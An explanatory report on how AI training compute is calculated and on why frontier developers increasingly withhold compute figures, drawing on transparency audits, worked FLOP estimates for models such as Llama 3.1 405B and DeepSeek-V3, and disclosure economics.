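# Secrecy and disclosure of AI training-compute figures by governments and companies

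## What a training-compute figure measures

Training compute is the amount of calculation a developer uses to train an AI model. It is one of the three main technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms, and the easiest to express as a single number. The developers of the largest models have mostly stopped publishing that number, and governments also withhold some of their own computing figures. Regulators receive some of the unpublished figures in confidence, and outsiders try to estimate the rest.

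Researchers relate training-compute figures to what models can do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), for instance, lists the training compute of dozens of models, up to the largest versions of GPT-3 and PaLM. Forecasters extrapolate from the figures. Epoch AI, a non-profit institute with a public database of more than 3,200 models, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Lawmakers use the figures to decide which models carry extra legal duties, and analysts use them to compare companies and countries. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that compute appeals to policymakers because it needs physical chips and people can easily measure, report and verify it, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to control. Measuring,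 reporting and verifying compute is easy, however, only if everyone agrees on what to count.

### Two ways to calculate it

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single arithmetic step, such as one addition or one multiplication. FLOP/s, often written FLOPS, is a measure of speed in operations per second. A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Meta's Llama 3 models, an English token averages about four characters. During a training run, the developer's software feeds tokens through the model, compares the model's prediction of each next token with the actual token, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error.

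The first formula follows from this procedure:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. *UberWeb* (2026) calls this the standard approximation and adds that only active parameters count in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for any given token.

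The second formula ignores the model and looks at the machines:

training compute ≈ number of chips × time × peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved

The last factor, utilization, accounts for the time chips spend waiting for memory and for each other. Developers often report the product of the first two factors, as chip-hours or GPU-hours.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters), has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the product of these two numbers by six gives an estimated training compute of 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta's own figure is 3.8 × 10²⁵. The match is weak evidence that either figure is accurate, since Meta probably used the same formula.

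Chip hours provide a more independent check. Microsoft Azure's *Meta-Llama-3.1-70B*, a copy of Meta's model card for the whole Llama 3.1 family, lists 30.84 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips for the 405B model. (The 39.3 million hours on the same card are the total for three models.) An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format that Meta used. At peak speed, the chips would have performed 1.10 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. Meta reports utilization of 38 to 43%, depending on the stage of training, and 41% for one of the configurations with 16,384 chips. At 41%, the total is 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a fifth more than the first formula gives.

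Two known omissions could account for most of the gap. Meta counted 466 interruptions in one 54-day period and put useful training time at just over 90% of elapsed time. If the 30.84 million hours include idle time, the machine-based figure should be up to a tenth lower. The first formula also leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates the tokens of a text to one another. NVIDIA gives a fuller count of 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for each sequence of 8,192 tokens, 9% more than the factor of six gives.

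| Calculation for Llama 3.1 405B | FLOP |
|---|---|
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| The same tokens at NVIDIA's fuller count | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Chip-hours at 41% utilization | 4.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Chip-hours at 41%, less a tenth for idle time | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |

The methods agree to within about 20% before correction and almost exactly after both corrections, though the right corrections are easier to find when you already know the result they should produce. An outsider without Meta's utilization figure would have to assume a value in the 30 to 50% range that Epoch AI regards as typical of large runs, and would get an estimate between 3.3 and 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

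Estimates can differ more for smaller models. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 15 trillion tokens, *UberWeb* gives 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP and *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) gives 9.46 × 10²³, almost a third more. This is most likely because only one of the two counts attention, which takes up a larger share of the computation in a small model.

### The final run, the development behind it and the installed chips

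So far this section has covered only the final training run, which produces the released model. Before that run, a company uses compute on experiments, failed attempts and models that nobody outside the company sees. Meta, for example, chose the size of Llama 3.1 405B by training a series of small models on compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP and extrapolating from the results. The model's training figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP excludes those runs. Development compute includes both this earlier work and the final run.

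*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that three companies of very different size each spent most of their research and development compute budget on something other than the final runs that produced their released models. In 2024, final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's budget of roughly $5 billion. The shares were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The MiniMax estimate depends heavily on a guess about one video model family, and falls to about 12% without it. The final runs' share of actual FLOP is probably higher than their share of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a big final run does.

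Compute capacity is the speed at which a company's or country's chips can compute, regardless of how they are used, whereas training compute is an amount of computation. Analysts often express capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would do the same work. Epoch AI rates the Anthropic–Amazon data center at New Carlisle at roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents. If all that capacity could go to one job at 40% utilization, it would complete the training computation for Llama 3.1 405B in about 38 hours. But owners also use their chips to serve customers and run experiments, so the size of a data center does not reveal the size of a training run. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on at most 16,000 of the 24,000 chips in the cluster it used.

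Readers confused the first two quantities in the case of DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts training at 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Pre-training, the long first stage on general text, took 2.664 million of these hours, an extension to longer texts took 119,000, and post-training, which turns the raw model into a usable assistant, took 5,000. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, this comes to $5.576 million. The next sentence of the report excludes the cost of "prior research and ablation experiments" from this figure. Ablation experiments are trial runs in which developers change one component at a time to see what it contributes.

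The $5.6 million figure drew far more attention than the costs it left out. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review for readers across academic disciplines, compares it with an estimated $50–100 million for GPT-4 and calls DeepSeek-V3 much more cost-efficient, without mentioning the excluded costs. If DeepSeek's final run took the same share of its research computing as at the three companies above, the full bill would be between $25 million and $58 million. This range is only illustrative, because the shares cover a year of a company's work on all its models and DeepSeek may not resemble any of the three.

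*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) mentions that some people doubted DeepSeek's numbers, but the published chip-hours are about what the model should have needed. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, the first formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To do that in 2.788 million hours, the chips had to reach about a third of their 16-bit peak, or about a sixth of their peak in the 8-bit format, which is twice as fast and which DeepSeek used for much of the work. Both shares fall within the 15 to 35% that Denain and Wu assume for pre-training on such chips. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used a somewhat different method and predicted 2.5 million hours. Outsiders cannot check the number of tokens this way and have only DeepSeek's word for it. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* also compares the training runs themselves, which is the fair comparison. DeepSeek-V3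 took 2.8 million hours and Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million. The runs differ elevenfold on those figures, but DeepSeek-V3's hours don't measure the cost of building it from nothing.

### Where the run begins and ends

Even a figure that covers only the final run depends on what is counted as part of that run. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99% of training compute, according to an essay by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, so a mistake about the remainder hardly changed the total. Newer training methods have made the remainder much larger.

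Reinforcement learning is the clearest case. The model attempts problems, a checker or a second model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to favor what scored well. Much of the compute goes to generating attempts, which takes about two operations per parameter per token instead of six, so the first formula no longer fits neatly. Training the scoring model may also have taken a lot of compute, which is usually left out of the count. For R1-Zero, a DeepSeek model with heavy reinforcement learning, the essay estimates that this stage used a fifth as much compute as pre-training. It also estimates that compute for such training was growing about tenfold every three to five months across the industry and could soon account for most of the total.

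Developers sometimes publish a figure for only one stage of training. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists a cost of $0.53 million for MiniMax-M1, which covers three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 chips but not the earlier pre-training.

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". *Scaling with Collapse* lists three different totals for Google's Gemma 3 12B. Its own training comes to 1.34 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding what appears to be the compute the teacher used to produce material to imitate brings the total to 2.46 × 10²⁴, and adding the teacher's training as well brings it to 5.80 × 10²⁴, more than four times the first figure. The largest total is defensible because much of the student's ability comes from the teacher. But if a teacher has ten students, adding up their totals would count its training ten times.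 The same question applies to DeepSeek-V3. Its developers distilled reasoning ability into it from one of their R1 models, and the 5,000 hours of post-training are hardly enough to have included making that model.

The compute used for synthetic data, which is text that one model writes to train another, is even harder to measure. Generating it for Microsoft's phi-4 took compute equal to about a quarter of the pre-training budget, which the essay treats as an extreme case. The AI Act counts this compute, but Epoch AI does not, and neither did President Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force. A developer that buys text generated by another company's model may be unable to count the compute, because the calculation requires the model's size, which the seller keeps secret.

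I doubt there is a correct boundary to find here, in the sense of one that would suit every user.

A figure for the total compute used to develop a model should include synthetic data generation and failed runs. If the figure is meant as a proxy for the model's abilities, it should include the compute used to train any teacher model, and perhaps give extra weight to reinforcement learning, which has lately improved abilities more per FLOP than further pre-training. For comparing models over many years, a narrow rule that everyone applies the same way is more useful than a complete one.

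### Published, confidential, estimated or unknown

Whatever a training-compute figure counts, a company can publish it or keep it confidential. Meta published its figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so anyone can use it and test it as described above. A company can also report a figure in confidence to a regulator or auditor who may not pass it on. Sastry and colleagues listed compulsory reporting by developers and cloud providers as one way for governments to monitor AI development, and warned that commercially sensitive information could leak.

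When a company publishes nothing usable, outsiders may still be able to estimate a model's training compute. Epoch AI has identified 33 models that it believes took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It worked from parameters and tokens or from chips and training time where it could, and from test scores where it could not. Its *Data on AI Models* grades such entries by reliability, from within a factor of 3 to within a factor of 30. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, thirteen times as much as Llama 3.1 405B.

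Training compute is unknown when there is too little information to estimate it, and one missing input can be enough. *Buy versus Build an LLM* has no token count for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, but it lists 2.1 million H100-hours, which imply between 2 and 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at ordinary utilization. For Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, it lists 47 billion active parameters but no token count, and 2,016 chips but no training hours, so each formula lacks one factor. Based on those entries alone, the run could have lasted a week or half a year.

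## What companies have published and what they have stopped publishing

Developers can publish a lot about a training run without giving its FLOP total, or give the total without explaining how they got it. Most audits score disclosure as yes or no, which hides these differences. The table sorts disclosure into five grades, with a real model as an example of each.

| Grade | Example | What the developer published |
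|---|---|---|
| FLOP total with its method | GPT-3 (2020) | About 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, with the calculation |
| Ingredients for a calculation | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | The model itself and the size of its training data |
| Relative claim | Grok 3 (2025) | Ten times the compute of earlier leading models |
| Vague remark | Gemini 2.5 (2025) | Whose machines did the training |
| Silence | Claude 4, Mistral Medium 3 (2025) | Nothing that met any of an audit's nine compute criteria |

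### From a full figure to silence

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed the model's 175 billion parameters, its 300 billion training tokens and the factor of six used to calculate total training compute from them, so anyone could redo the calculation. Meta disclosed slightly less for Llama 3.1 405B, giving a total without the method used to calculate it.

When a company publishes only the inputs to a compute calculation, readers have to work out the total themselves. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is an open-weight model, so its parameter count is known. *What Carries Forward* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) reports that DeepSeek disclosed the size of the training data but nothing about compute or hardware. Those two figures are enough to estimate a rough total with the first formula. Readers can also estimate the total for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, because its chip-hours are public.

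Relative claims usually reveal little about how much compute a company used. When xAI announced Grok 3 in February 2025, it claimed ten times the compute of previous state-of-the-art models but didn't name them. Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 were both arguably state of the art at the time. Ten times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B is 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and ten times that of DeepSeek-V3 is 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an elevenfold difference.

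OpenAI declined to give GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute or data in its 2023 technical report, citing competition and safety. It did disclose that it had predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the compute. Outsiders don't know how much compute those smaller models used, so they can't calculate GPT-4's training compute from this ratio.

In *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI moved from research papers, the main documents for GPT-3 and GPT-4, to a mixture of system cards (documents about a model's safety testing and deployment), model pages and release notes. For GPT-5.4, released in 2026, they report that OpenAI's documentation covers how much text the model can handle, the length of its answers, its adjustable reasoning effort and the tools it can use, which are the things a customer needs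 to know. They also note that OpenAI presents GPT-5 as a system with a router that sends each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. A single training-compute figure for "GPT-5" would therefore need a note on which models it covered.

### Thirteen companies on one scale

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a yearly audit of companies that build foundation models, which are general-purpose models that others adapt to many tasks. For the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using each company's flagship model. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the team compiled reports on the other six from public documents with help from an AI agent. Two team members scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies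 could then respond, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

Nine of the indicators concern compute: the amount used in the final training run, the amount including research and development, the run's duration, the hardware, the provider, energy, carbon emissions, water, and how the company divides compute among its teams.

| Company and model | Compute indicators met, of nine |
|---|---|
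| IBM (Granite 3.3), Writer (Palmyra X5) | 9 |
| DeepSeek (DeepSeek-R1) | 4 |
| AI21 Labs (Jamba 1.6), Meta (Llama 4) | 2 |
| Alibaba (Qwen 3), Amazon (Nova Premier), Google (Gemini 2.5), xAI (Grok 3) | 1 |
| Anthropic (Claude 4), Midjourney (V7), Mistral (Medium 3), OpenAI (o3) | 0 |

Only IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, disclosed the compute used for the final run. Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI each earned one point, which must have been for naming the provider, because exactly nine companies met that indicator and exactly nine scored above zero. Google's provider was already well known.

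IBM and Writer also gave costs, which help show how much of a model's development goes into the final training run. IBM put the total for its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, of which the final pre-training run took $2 million. Writer estimated $7–8 million, with $6 million for compute and about $1.5 million for research and development. The final run's share is a fifth for IBM and, on the index team's reading, about four fifths for Writer. Companies may draw the line between research and training in different places. An outsider could not use either ratio with much confidence to estimate a development total from a final run.

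Wan and colleagues add that the developers that disclosed least are those whose models probably used the most compute, according to Epoch AI's estimates. This comparison is somewhat circular, because Epoch AI has the least information about those models. Still, nobody seriously doubts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI train on a much larger scale than IBM does with an 8-billion-parameter model. But scale cannot fully explain the lack of disclosure, because Mistral and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, also scored zero, and no one ranks them among the largest users of compute.

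### Why 58 and 40 are not comparable

The average score over all 100 indicators was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, lists the drop among its highlights and states that AI companies grew less transparent. They may have, but these averages are poor evidence of it because almost everything about the measurement changed between the 2024 and 2025 editions.

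Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new and 9 were unchanged. The team made the other 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging old ones. Several became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for any clear description of its model's capabilities, however general, but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. A few became easier to meet. A developer that rents its machines, for example, can now get credit for naming the party that holds the energy data.

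The set of companies scored also changed. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that the team scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 points each. Without those two, the 2025 average would be about 45.5, so including them explains less than half of the fall.

Participation probably mattered more. Fourteen companies submitted reports in 2024 and seven in 2025. Writing the 2024 reports led companies to publish new information on 16.6 indicators on average, and several gave FLOP totals and hardware for the first time. A company that skips the next report can lose those points without withdrawing anything. Mistral submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its score fell by 37 points. Anthropic did the same and lost only 5. Meta submitted both times and lost 29, so a missing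 report cannot explain its drop.

The comparison is somewhat fairer for compute alone, because the team left those indicators largely unchanged, apart from separating the final run more clearly from development. At least one company did stop publishing. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024, along with its energy use and carbon emissions. It submitted a report again in 2025 but disclosed none of these figures.

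### Release by release

The index compares companies, and a company's score can change just because it has a new flagship model. Islam and Zaman instead followed families of models. They applied 24 of the index's indicators to what developers had written about pre-training for 41 entries from 17 families. Each entry was one release or a group of variants documented together. Four of the 24 indicators concern compute: the final-run total, duration, hardware and provider. ChatGPT assigned the first labels and both authors then checked every one, though the second author saw the first author's labels.

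Two of the 41 entries met the final-run criterion: OLMo 2, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, and Cerebras-GPT, from a chip maker. None of the 27 open-weight entries did. (The audit classes those two among 14 "open-source" entries, whose developers also release training code and data.)

Only two of the 41 entries met the criterion for compute, but that count makes disclosure look worse than it is. To meet the criterion, a developer must give a total to at least one significant figure and explain how it measured or estimated it. Llama 3.1 scored zero because Meta stated a total of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP but did not describe its method. The most thoroughly documented large run of its time therefore got the same score as a release with no figure at all. However, 37 of the 41 entries met the criterion for data size, and every model in the audit has a known parameter count. A reader could use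 the first formula to produce a usable estimate for most of those 37 in a minute or two, provided the developer gave the data size in tokens and did not train on the same data many times over.

The four entries that missed the data-size criterion are Google's Gemma 3 and all three from Mistral, though *Scaling with Collapse* gives totals for Gemma 3. Less is available for Ministral 3, Mistral's most recent entry. It scored zero on all four compute indicators, and its token count earned no credit, though the model's size is known. Mistral's technical reports have disclosed little from the start. Its first entry, Mistral 7B, met one of the 24 indicators, and Ministral 3 meets three.

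Between successive releases in the same family, Islam and Zaman counted six gains and ten losses on the compute indicators. Sorted by indicator, they look like this:

| Indicator | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Final-run compute | 1 | 1 |
| Duration | 0 | 1 |
| Hardware | 3 | 4 |
| Provider | 2 | 4 |

This is weak evidence of decline. If gains and losses were equally likely and independent, a split at least as uneven as six to ten would occur nearly half the time. The audit's design also makes it more likely to find losses. It covers what was available in 2026, so older releases had had years to accumulate documentation, and it carries an earlier disclosure forward only where the developer said explicitly that it still applied. The authors stress that a loss does not mean that anyone withdrew a document or tried to conceal anything.

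Only the OLMo family's score for final-run compute changed, gaining the point with OLMo 2 and losing it with OLMo 3. The loss matters little, because the institute publishes OLMo's data, code and weights, so anyone can calculate the total compute. DeepSeek's record is more worrying. Its total score stayed at 6 out of 24 for three entries, then fell to 5 with DeepSeek-V3, 4 with V3.2 and 3 with V4-Flash. DeepSeek-V3 earned credit for its hardware, but the two later releases earned no compute credit.

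Scoring also involves judgment. Wan and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 credit for duration, hardware and provider, while Islam and Zaman gave DeepSeek-V3, R1's base model, credit for hardware only. Their narrower scope may explain part of the discrepancy, but a one-point difference on one of these scales should not carry much weight.

The sample also contains no closed models, which is a larger limitation for this report. Islam and Zaman required that the base model be available to outsiders and normally that it have a technical report, so GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are missing. Their audit therefore covers only the part of the industry where disclosure is best.

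### The longer record

*Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) covers both closed and open models over a longer period. The paper is about environmental impact, but its disclosure categories partly cover training compute. It sorts the 754 models from 2010 to early 2025 in Epoch AI's list of notable models into three groups: direct disclosure, where the developer reported energy or emissions; indirect disclosure, where the developer published training compute or released the weights; and no disclosure.

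Between 2010 and 2018, only 17% of models came with indirect information, and none came with direct information. Disclosure improved from 2019 as researchers began to worry about energy use and open weights became more common. Direct disclosure peaked in 2022 at 10% of that year's models. It then fell sharply, and by the first quarter of 2025 most notable models again came with no disclosure.

Disclosure has therefore declined from a brief high point. Before 2019 hardly anyone published these figures, most likely because training was cheap and nobody asked for them. Developers who omit them today do so after a period when their competitors published them, as did OpenAI itself. The timing of the decline also fits the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Luccioni and colleagues connect the reversal to the commercial turn after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, which is plausible, but a count of models by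 year cannot establish a cause. The count also doesn't separate the disclosure of compute from the release of weights, so a fall in indirect disclosure could mean that developers published fewer compute figures, released fewer open models, or both.

A published energy figure can also help estimate training compute. Luccioni and colleagues list a published value of 3,500 megawatt-hours for pre-training Llama 4 Scout. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so this much energy would run H100s for about 5 million chip-hours, roughly a sixth of what Llama 3.1 405B needed.

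Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their newest and most resource-intensive models. Without those figures, outsiders can use neither formula. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but Stanford HAI warns that this probably understates the real growth because the leading companies have stopped reporting theirs. Developers also released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code.

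The same report states that American companies have not directly reported their models' training compute in recent years. This is a fair description of the companies at the frontier, but it is not literally true of all American companies. IBM and Writer are exceptions, and Meta gave its total for Llama 3.1 in 2024.

Counting models also understates the lack of disclosure most users face, because usage is concentrated in a few models. Luccioni and colleagues checked the 20 most-used models in May 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models and publishes its traffic data. Sixteen had no disclosure, and they accounted for 84% of usage by volume of text. Models with indirect disclosure accounted for 14%, and the only model with direct disclosure, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, accounted for 2%. For training compute, the 84% is if anything too low, because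 a model counted as indirectly disclosed if its weights were public, even if the developer had published nothing about the training run. OpenRouter's customers are not typical, however, because they deliberately choose among models, including open ones, whereas someone who opens the ChatGPT app uses whatever OpenAI provides.

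## Why companies withhold the figure

Companies seldom give a reason for leaving training-compute figures out of their model documents. The best-known exception is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which cites "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Most other accounts of companies' motives are inferred from what a company would gain or lose by publishing.

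### Reasons on record

OpenAI gave two reasons, competition and safety, for everything it left out, from the model's size to its training method, and did not say which reason applied to which item. Competition could apply to every item, but safety is harder to apply to a compute total. Someone trying to build a dangerous model could use a description of the training method, but a FLOP total would give them neither the method nor the chips. The safety case for withholding the total therefore depends mostly on how rivals would react to seeing it.

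OpenAI also planned to share further technical details with third parties of its own choosing, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. A year later, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*, the scorecard for GPT-4 in the 2024 transparency index, quoted the sentence to justify a score of zero for data size.

Wan and colleagues heard other reasons when they invited companies to take part in the 2025 index. Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and four others declined. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency did not suit companies that sell to businesses, and a third said its team was too busy. None of these reasons is specific to compute. The second is hard to reconcile with the results, since the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. Being too busy is a believable reason not to report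 on 100 indicators, but a developer that plans a large training run already knows roughly how much compute it will take.

Wan and colleagues mention that Anthropic and Google also cite security as a reason for withholding some information, but do not say whether that includes compute. For compute, they conjecture that companies that invest heavily in it may see it as a core competitive advantage and conceal it deliberately. They add that shared incentives cannot explain why IBM met every compute indicator and Mistral met none, and they attribute much of the difference to each company's own choices.

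### What a rival could work out

The competitive argument for withholding a compute figure is that rivals could use it to work out whether a model did well because of better methods or just more chips. Suppose a developer's own models score 60 on a public exam when trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, 70 with 10²⁵ and 80 with 10²⁶. A competitor then releases a model that scores 80. Without a compute figure, the developer cannot tell which explanation is right. If the competitor publishes a figure of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer can see that its own methods would have needed four times as much compute and that it should look for better ones. If the figure is 10²⁶, the two companies' methods are about equally good, and the developer can catch up by buying chips.

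This comparison is valid only if both companies count training compute the same way. Including the teacher model's training more than quadrupled the total for Google's Gemma 3 12B, so a difference in counting could explain the whole fourfold gap. The competitor may also have prepared its model for that particular exam, or let it use more computation while answering.

Rivals may also know much of this already. Epoch AI says its better estimates are within a factor of 3 of the true figure, and a company that trains large models itself can probably do better. Researchers also move between companies. On training strategy, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an Anthropic researcher who came from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Publishing the figure would make a rival's estimate more accurate, which has some value, but the rival would still have to find the better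 method.

OpenAI's handling of its GPT-4 predictions fits the competitive motive. The curve that it fitted to the smaller models has this form:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

L is the loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, and C is training compute. The constants a and b set how the error falls as compute grows, and c is the error that more compute cannot remove. OpenAI published the graph, along with one for results on HumanEval, a public set of programming problems, but in both it set GPT-4's compute to 1 and showed the smaller models as fractions of it. Readers can see that performance improved predictably with compute, but they cannot compare OpenAI's models with their own at the same number of FLOP. This is only weak evidence of the motive, because a company withholding the figure for any other reason would have had to label the axis the same way.

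A compute figure could also reveal a company's plans and its supply of chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000. Such a run would probably have used about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. If a company published such a figure, a rival could estimate how many chips the company could put on one job and how many it had left for customers and experiments.

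There is some documentary evidence that companies withhold the figure for competitive reasons. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the prospectus that Anthropic published before a planned stock-market listing. In it, Anthropic warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply its computing and also compete with it, may "gain insight" into its business and its compute requirements that "could inform their competitive strategies". The warning suggests that Anthropic considers this information commercially valuable, although companies tend to list even remote risks in a prospectus.

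However, the warning concerns Anthropic's need for capacity and reveals little about the compute used for any one model. The three rivals learn of that need because they supply the capacity, so keeping a figure from the public would not keep it from them. A training total describes chips that a company was using months earlier, so a contract for future capacity is a much better guide to its plans.

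### Legal thresholds, criticism and export controls

Some laws impose extra duties on models above a compute threshold, which may give companies another reason to withhold the figure. Withholding it doesn't remove those duties, which depend on the compute used, and outsiders can still list the model, as Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP shows. Withholding would help most near the threshold, where the decision whether to count compute used for synthetic data or a teacher model could determine which side a model falls on. A company that had published a total using one definition might find it awkward to give a regulator a lower one. This explanation is only a reasonable guess about what a company's lawyers would advise.

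There is slightly more evidence that companies withhold the figure because they fear criticism over energy use. Wan and colleagues found that ten of the thirteen companies disclosed none of the key information about the environmental impact of building their models. Some companies instead publish the impact of an average exchange with a user, a much smaller and more reassuring number. Companies also have reason to worry about public opinion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports that American regulators are examining who should pay for the grid connections that data centers need, and that Anthropic has promised to cover the full cost of grid upgrades for its own data centers.

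Even so, a training total would add little to that dispute. At 700 watts each, the chips that trained Llama 3.1 405B used about 22 gigawatt-hours, which a one-gigawatt data center uses in less than a day. Grok 4's training run is estimated to have been thirteen times larger, and if its chips were equally efficient, it would account for less than two weeks of such a center's consumption. People who live near a data center can see it being built, and their electricity bills depend on its total demand, whatever share goes to training.

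Chinese developers risk a different embarrassment. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, so a very large training total could suggest that a company had more of them than it could have bought legally. But a FLOP total is less revealing than information about hardware, because it does not identify the chips. A company could have reached the same total with older chips over a longer time, with Chinese chips, or with machines rented in another country.

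DeepSeek's record fits this distinction. Between DeepSeek-V3 and V4-Flash, it stopped publishing hardware details that could reveal its chips but kept publishing enough information to estimate its compute. This is suggestive, but DeepSeek may have had commercial reasons or may simply have written a shorter report. A company's nationality alone does not explain much about its disclosure, since DeepSeek-R1 met more of the 2025 index's compute indicators than the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI combined.

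### Why buyers and investors tolerate silence

Economists have a general argument that this kind of secrecy should break down. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981. In a simple example, firms sell products whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each firm knows its product's value and can prove it or stay silent, but cannot lie. Buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth.

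If every firm stayed silent, buyers would pay the average, 0.5. Any firm worth more than 0.5 would then gain by disclosing. Once those firms had disclosed, buyers would know that the silent ones were worth between 0 and 0.5, and would pay them only 0.25. Firms worth more than 0.25 would then disclose, and so on down to the bottom. Nearly every firm ends up disclosing because buyers take silence as a sign of low value. Economists call this process unravelling.

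Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that a cost of disclosure can stop the process partway. Suppose disclosure costs 0.2, so that a firm of value v keeps v − 0.2 if it discloses. If every firm below some cutoff t stays silent, buyers pay those firms their average value, t/2. A firm exactly at the cutoff does equally well either way:

t − 0.2 = t/2, so t = 0.4

Suppose firms' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and disclosure costs a firm 0.2. Firms worth less than 0.4 then stay silent, and buyers pay 0.2 for each of them, which is their average value. A firm worth 0.3 would keep only 0.1 if it disclosed, so it stays silent, while a firm worth 0.5 would keep 0.3, so it discloses. If disclosure cost 0.5 or more, no firm would disclose.

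The companies thought to use the most compute disclose the least. If more compute simply meant a more valuable company, the model would predict that large users would publish their figures and small users would not.

One reason is that a high figure can suggest strength or waste, and a low one can suggest efficiency or a shortage of chips. Transformer describes how people read such figures in opposite ways. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was a very large model that many observers found disappointing. GPT-5 then used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, which seemed to confirm headlines that scaling was dead. Yet when xAI spent heavily on Grok, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that the company had tried to "brute force their way to a result". Unravelling starts when the firm with the best news discloses it, so it cannot start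 if nobody agrees which news is best.

The cost of disclosure may also rise with the figure, because a larger run is more likely to interest rivals, cross a legal threshold and attract critics. Suppose the example is changed so that disclosure is free for firms worth up to 0.6 and costs 0.6 for any firm worth more. In equilibrium, buyers pay silent firms about 0.49. Every firm above 0.6 stays silent, because even the most valuable would keep only 0.4 if it disclosed. Firms below 0.49 also stay silent, because buyers cannot distinguish them from the firms at the top, so only firms between 0.49 and 0.6 disclose.

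The numbers are invented, and a different cost would produce a different pattern. But the example shows how a smaller company can benefit from withholding its compute figure when the largest companies withhold theirs. That might be partly why Mistral and Midjourney disclosed no more about compute than OpenAI did.

Two other features of the market probably matter more. Customers can test a model directly and compare prices, so they have little need to infer its quality from its training compute. Outsiders also cannot verify a total published for a closed model, whereas the theory assumes that firms can prove what they disclose. Transformer reports that some people credit xAI with a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, while other estimates are closer to 10²⁶.

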